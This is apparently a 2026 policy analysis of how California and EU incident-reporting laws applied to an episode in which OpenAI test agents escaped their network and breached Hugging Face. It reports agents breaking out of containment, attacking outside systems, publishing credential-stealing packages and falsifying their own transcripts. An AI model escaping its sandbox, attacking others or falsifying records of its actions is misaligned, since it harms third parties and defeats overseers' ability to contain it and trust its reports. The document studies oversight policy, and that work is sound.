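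Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, and a more capable unreleased model.

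OpenAI was gathering the kind of evidence that safety laws call for. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should find out the most a model can do, which can involve testing it with fewer safeguards. An accurate score would have shown that the models were good at hacking, but it would not have measured how they behaved or how well OpenAI had contained them, which is where the failures occurred.

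Outsiders could not at first tell how alarming the incident was. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI did not answer in its initial account, such as how hard the network was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, and how long OpenAI took to notice. If the network was badly built, developers mainly need better test facilities, but an escape from a well-built network would raise much greater concern about the models.

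### Why state law probably required no report

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define the same way. Three of the four kinds require actual harm. The theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone, and other harm counts only if it is catastrophic as the laws define it. The Hugging Face incident caused no such harm.

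The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show a material increase in catastrophic risk. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exclusion fits the wording better. They point out that OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks rather than to provoke deception.

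In July, Arnold and Llerena also doubted whether the models had deceived anyone. LawAI later reported that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, which makes deception much easier to argue. The risk condition remains the main obstacle, because a developer must decide whether an incident with no injuries and limited damage points to a material increase in the risk of mass harm, and it can plausibly decide that it does not.

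SB 53's compute threshold is a separate obstacle, because developers must report only incidents that involve models above it. For other foundation models, reporting is "encouraged, but not required", according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. McCandlish blamed this rule for the law's failure to cover the incident, but according to LawAI, it cannot be determined from public information whether the unreleased model that did most of the damage was above or below the 10^26 threshold.

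If the model's training compute was below the threshold, OpenAI had no duty to report that model's part in the incident, however serious it was. Even if the compute was above the threshold, the definition of a critical safety incident might still have excused OpenAI from reporting. California's AB 1 would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, which would fix the first problem but not the second.

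Even when developers must report an incident, SB 53 requires little detail. A report only has to give the date, briefly describe what happened, explain why the law covers it and state whether the developer was using the model internally. The reports are confidential, and the public sees only annual totals.

### Gaps in the EU's reporting duty

LawAI doubts that the EU's system works better, even though OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about Hugging Face. Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents", but the AI Act defines that term only for AI systems, meaning products built on models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly apply to Hugging Face, and "property" seems to mean physical objects.

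The European Commission's guidelines partly fill this gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Their wording is broad enough to cover a model that attacks someone else, and the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, supports that reading. But the guidelines are not binding. Separate draft guidance on serious incidents does not fill the gap because, as the law firm Freshfields notes, it covers only high-risk systems.

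Another problem is that the Act may not fully cover unreleased models. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and cep suggests that this exclusion may have applied to the incident. LawAI thinks the Act did apply, because the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released before the agents got into Hugging Face. In that case, a useful report on the incident had to cover the unreleased model too. If an attack involved only unreleased models, the provider might have no clear duty to report it, although the Commission's view that a provider's duties begin with a model's pre-training suggests that it would.

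Two other incidents show that the doubt matters. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects legal uncertainty is at least part of the reason.

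LawAI wants the AI Office to state that attacks by models count as serious incidents, and to include near misses that reveal a material increase in risk. It also suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation regulators do. This would encourage openness, but the protection should not cover reckless companies, because they could then avoid a fine simply by reporting.

### California's proposed remedies

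After the incident, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security. The order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the state's Government Operations Agency published on 18 November.

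The report proposes that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testers check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

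The governor's summary says the standards should apply to all AI companies and mentions no compute threshold. If the legislature took that literally, models below 10^26 would no longer be exempt, but small firms that pose little risk would also have to follow the rules.

California has already passed some of the measures needed. In September, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for risk, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Most of the remaining measures need new legislation, and AB 1 would enact some of them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

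Of these remedies, independent checks before the test would probably have done the most to prevent the Hugging Face incident. A state standard could require an independent check of a network's isolation before developers switch off a model's filters on it. Shutdown authority would have helped less, because Hugging Face had already stopped the attack when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, and the state cannot shut down a model that nobody has identified. The state could still have kept OpenAI from restarting its tests until the company had fixed the problem.

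LawAI recommends requiring developers to report events such as a model carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's controls, even if no one was harmed. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below 10^26 operations and those still in training. The Office of Emergency Services could compel records and testimony, and developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. With those powers, the state could have put Arnold and Llerena's questions to OpenAI directly.

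### Cost, capacity and false confidence

More reports and tests cost money, and paperwork can distract a developer from handling an emergency. Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a short notice first and the details later, and use periodic reports for less urgent matters. They also note that most of the cost comes from producing the information, so sharing it with other authorities adds little. These points answer the concerns about incident reports well, but are less convincing for independent testing at every stage, which could delay releases and be hard for a small company to afford. Limiting the full programme to large developers, as AB 1 does with its state-assigned evaluators, would avoid much of that burden.

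A shortage of evaluators may be harder to overcome. An early version of SB 53 postponed independent audits until 2030 to give a "nascent industry" of auditors time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The legislature then dropped the audits. Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs a stronger evaluation system.

Evaluating these models could require many specialists. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If a thorough evaluation takes six specialists three months, one team can examine four models a year, and 32 models would need eight teams, or 48 people. Repeated checks during training would require more. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that few groups are trusted with the work. Hashim writes in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* that the federal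 FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would require annual compliance audits of larger developers, which would add to the demand.

Supporters can reply that auditors will not appear until the law creates steady work for them, and that SB 813 and AB 1405 give them a way to qualify. That is reasonable, but the state should expect too few auditors in the first years and use the best ones on the riskiest models. If it requires a certificate for every model before enough people can do the work, the certificates will be based on superficial audits.

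Superficial checks could be worse than none if they persuade people to trust a dangerous model. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that rules covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Audits could do the same. An earlier version of SB 53 included audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, so a developer with a weak protocol could have passed.

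State-set standards would reduce this problem by giving auditors firmer criteria. Evaluators can also report their results precisely. Readers learn far more from "no escape in 3,000 tests on this network, with filters on" than from "passed", and can see that nobody has tested the model with the filters off.
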